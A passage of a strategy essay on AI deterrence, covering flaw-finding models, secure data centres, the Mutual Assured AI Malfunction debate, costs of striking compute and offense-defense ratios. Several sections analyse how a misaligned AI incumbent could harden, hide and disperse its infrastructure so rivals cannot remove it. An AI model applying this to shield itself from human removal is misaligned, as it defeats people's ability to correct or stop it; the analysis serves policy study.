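Garfinkel and Dafoe also model the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and each side finds some at random. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those it found and the defender missed. If both sides find 100, the attacker can use about 90. If both find 500, it can use about 250. If both find 900, the number is about 90 again, and if both find all 1,000, it is zero.

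A larger incumbent can do better. If it finds 990 flaws and the challenger finds 100, the challenger can expect to have found about one that the incumbent missed. One may be enough if it gives access to a network that many sites share. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is unrealistic for an incumbent that keeps rewriting its software. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender.

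RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that would run finished models and could keep out hackers working for advanced states. These data centers would divide their systems into strictly separate parts and use links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says they could be built now with existing technology. One-way links would be less useful for training across many sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging results. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that AI developers' security is "remarkably lax", most developers are also far from this standard.

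Even if a human-led incumbent buried every data centre, it could still have to bargain with a rival that could destroy its cities. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think that countries behind in AI could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. A challenger could also prepare many different ways to retaliate, as Generous and colleagues recommend for the United States, so that no one breakthrough could disable them all.

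This threat may not work against a misaligned incumbent. Generous and colleagues warn that an AI outside human control might not weigh costs as governments do, or respond to threats at all. If it cared nothing for cities, its rivals could threaten only its factories and computers, which it would protect best. The premise that nobody can get around the protection is therefore more plausible for a misaligned AI, the incumbent that people would most want to remove.

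### Striking before the protection is complete

Suppose the incumbent has 100 sites and adds all three protections in the table to 20 of them each year. An unprotected site costs $5 million to destroy and a protected one costs $1 billion. A rival that wants to destroy half the sites, and can tell which are protected, starts with the unprotected ones.

For the first two years, this attack costs $250 million, the same as if the incumbent had built nothing. By the end of the second year, the incumbent has spent $16 billion on protection. After three years, only 40 unprotected sites remain, so the rival also has to destroy ten protected ones, and the cost rises to $10.2 billion. After five years, the attack costs $50 billion.

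The rival therefore has about two and a half years in which an attack is cheap, and it can see when that period will end. It might attack even if it felt no immediate danger, because it would soon lose the chance. The incumbent can shorten the period by building faster, or by starting before anyone expects it to become dominant.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Analysts have argued since March 2025 about whether governments would make such an attack. The debate began with *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival, because that state could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of an AI that could then threaten everyone.

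The rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, describes possible cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The resulting standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the subject of the model of strikes on compute.

MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that large data centres produce too much heat to be put underground easily, and that protecting a project in the near term would slow it and make it less competitive. They want states to avoid fortifying projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, to allow inspections, and to make clear in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects. The 1972 treaty on missile defences was also meant to make both sides safer by leaving them vulnerable.

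The strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 support the claim that existing sites are easy to damage. The claim about competitiveness is true of burial, which could take years, but it is weaker for other measures. For example, splitting the one-gigawatt data centre into twenty sites added only about 4 per cent to its cost.

Fortification is also an unclear sign of a state's intentions. The UAE is considering it because of Iran's attacks, but a state preparing to dominate its rivals might build much the same defenses.

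### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites, or hide and harden the project. They also argue that hardening could deter an attack, because a government that might risk war for a 60 per cent chance of stopping a rival's project would be much less likely to do so for a 10 per cent chance.

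They suggest that the United States could combine hardening and secrecy with a threat of massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear limits and rules for escalation.

Their other objections come from comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, whereas AI improves in small steps, and it isn't clear which step should lead to war. Governments may also fail to see how powerful a rival's AI has become. Even if they see it, they may hesitate to attack, because most people regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. An American policy statement of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

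Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison is misleading because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project to stop it, as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and the sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who did it. This answers the worry about identifying the attacker, but the victim might still work out who was responsible and retaliate. Unlike Iran, China and the United States could do so with nuclear weapons.

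Hendrycks and Khoja propose a limit that states could enforce on "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that carry out AI research without people. They don't think the limit has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to have wanted to test where that threshold lies.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), gives a different reason to doubt the threat of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its argument that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to attack and that an attack would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Continuing carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the project, while halting loses it for certain,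 so the government continues unless it fears some further punishment.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could still push states towards safer methods. With the same numbers, if the government has to give up only fully automated research, and loses a fifth of the project's value by doing so, giving in is better than a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. But the rival would have to know whether people were still taking part in the research, which is much harder to check from outside than whether a data centre is running.

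The speed of AI progress also matters. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis, starts from an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that countries agree to stop developing the most advanced AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. MIRI published the critique, but Abecassis was writing for himself. The proposal works only if other countries can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

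Abecassis argues that automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to set their limit well before research became fully automated, when the danger would be harder to prove.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

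Mazarr returned to the dispute in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The model of strikes on compute involved only several dozen targets, so his objection is stronger if states disperse their projects. He also fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

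As an alternative, he proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. They would also hide, disperse, harden and defend their AI infrastructure. He accepts that promises alone wouldn't create enough trust. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

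Mazarr considers his plan closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, while MAIM depends on each side being able to destroy the other's AI projects.

He expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains complete dominance. If he is right, protecting AI projects makes war less likely, because neither side can gain much by attacking and neither has to rush. But if one country could achieve dominance within months, the same protection might keep its rivals from stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for leaving projects vulnerable is much stronger in that situation.

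### Who survives in four cases

The table shows who would survive if both sides had the same R and each spent a tenth of its resources on attack and a tenth on protection. A high R is 200 and a low R is 0.1. In the very unequal case, the incumbent has 100 times the challenger's resources.

| | Near-equal resources | Very unequal resources |
|---|---|---|
| High R | Both survive almost intact | The incumbent survives almost intact, and the challenger keeps about half its assets |
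| Low R | Either can destroy the other, so survival may depend on who strikes first | The incumbent keeps about 90 per cent of its assets, and the challenger loses everything |

A high R protects both sides. In the very unequal case, raising R from 0.1 to 200 saves the challenger from destruction but also makes the incumbent almost impossible to damage. Decoys and tunnels that could help a small, aligned AI survive could therefore also keep a misaligned incumbent in power.

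The incumbent's size doesn't protect it if R is low enough. A challenger with a hundredth of the incumbent's resources could destroy everything the incumbent has if R were below 0.01. In the one-gigawatt example, R for a single surface data centre was 0.0008 against missiles. The challenger could therefore destroy all such data centres, provided its missiles could reach them and the incumbent had done nothing more to protect them.

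The two sides may also have different ratios. If a challenger that hid its computers had an R of 200, and the incumbent's large, visible sites had an R of 0.005, the challenger would keep half its assets and could destroy all of the incumbent's. To avoid this, the incumbent would have to raise its own R above 0.01, which is far easier than keeping R above 100, as the challenger must.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models how such ratios affect the welfare of two states. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with small forces. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively cheap. They do worst in between, where they need large forces to prevent war and any war is large. Raising R from a very low level could therefore make both sides worse off before it makes them safer. However,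 the model measures the welfare of the two states, and if one of them were a misaligned AI, its welfare would be a poor guide to that of the people living under it.
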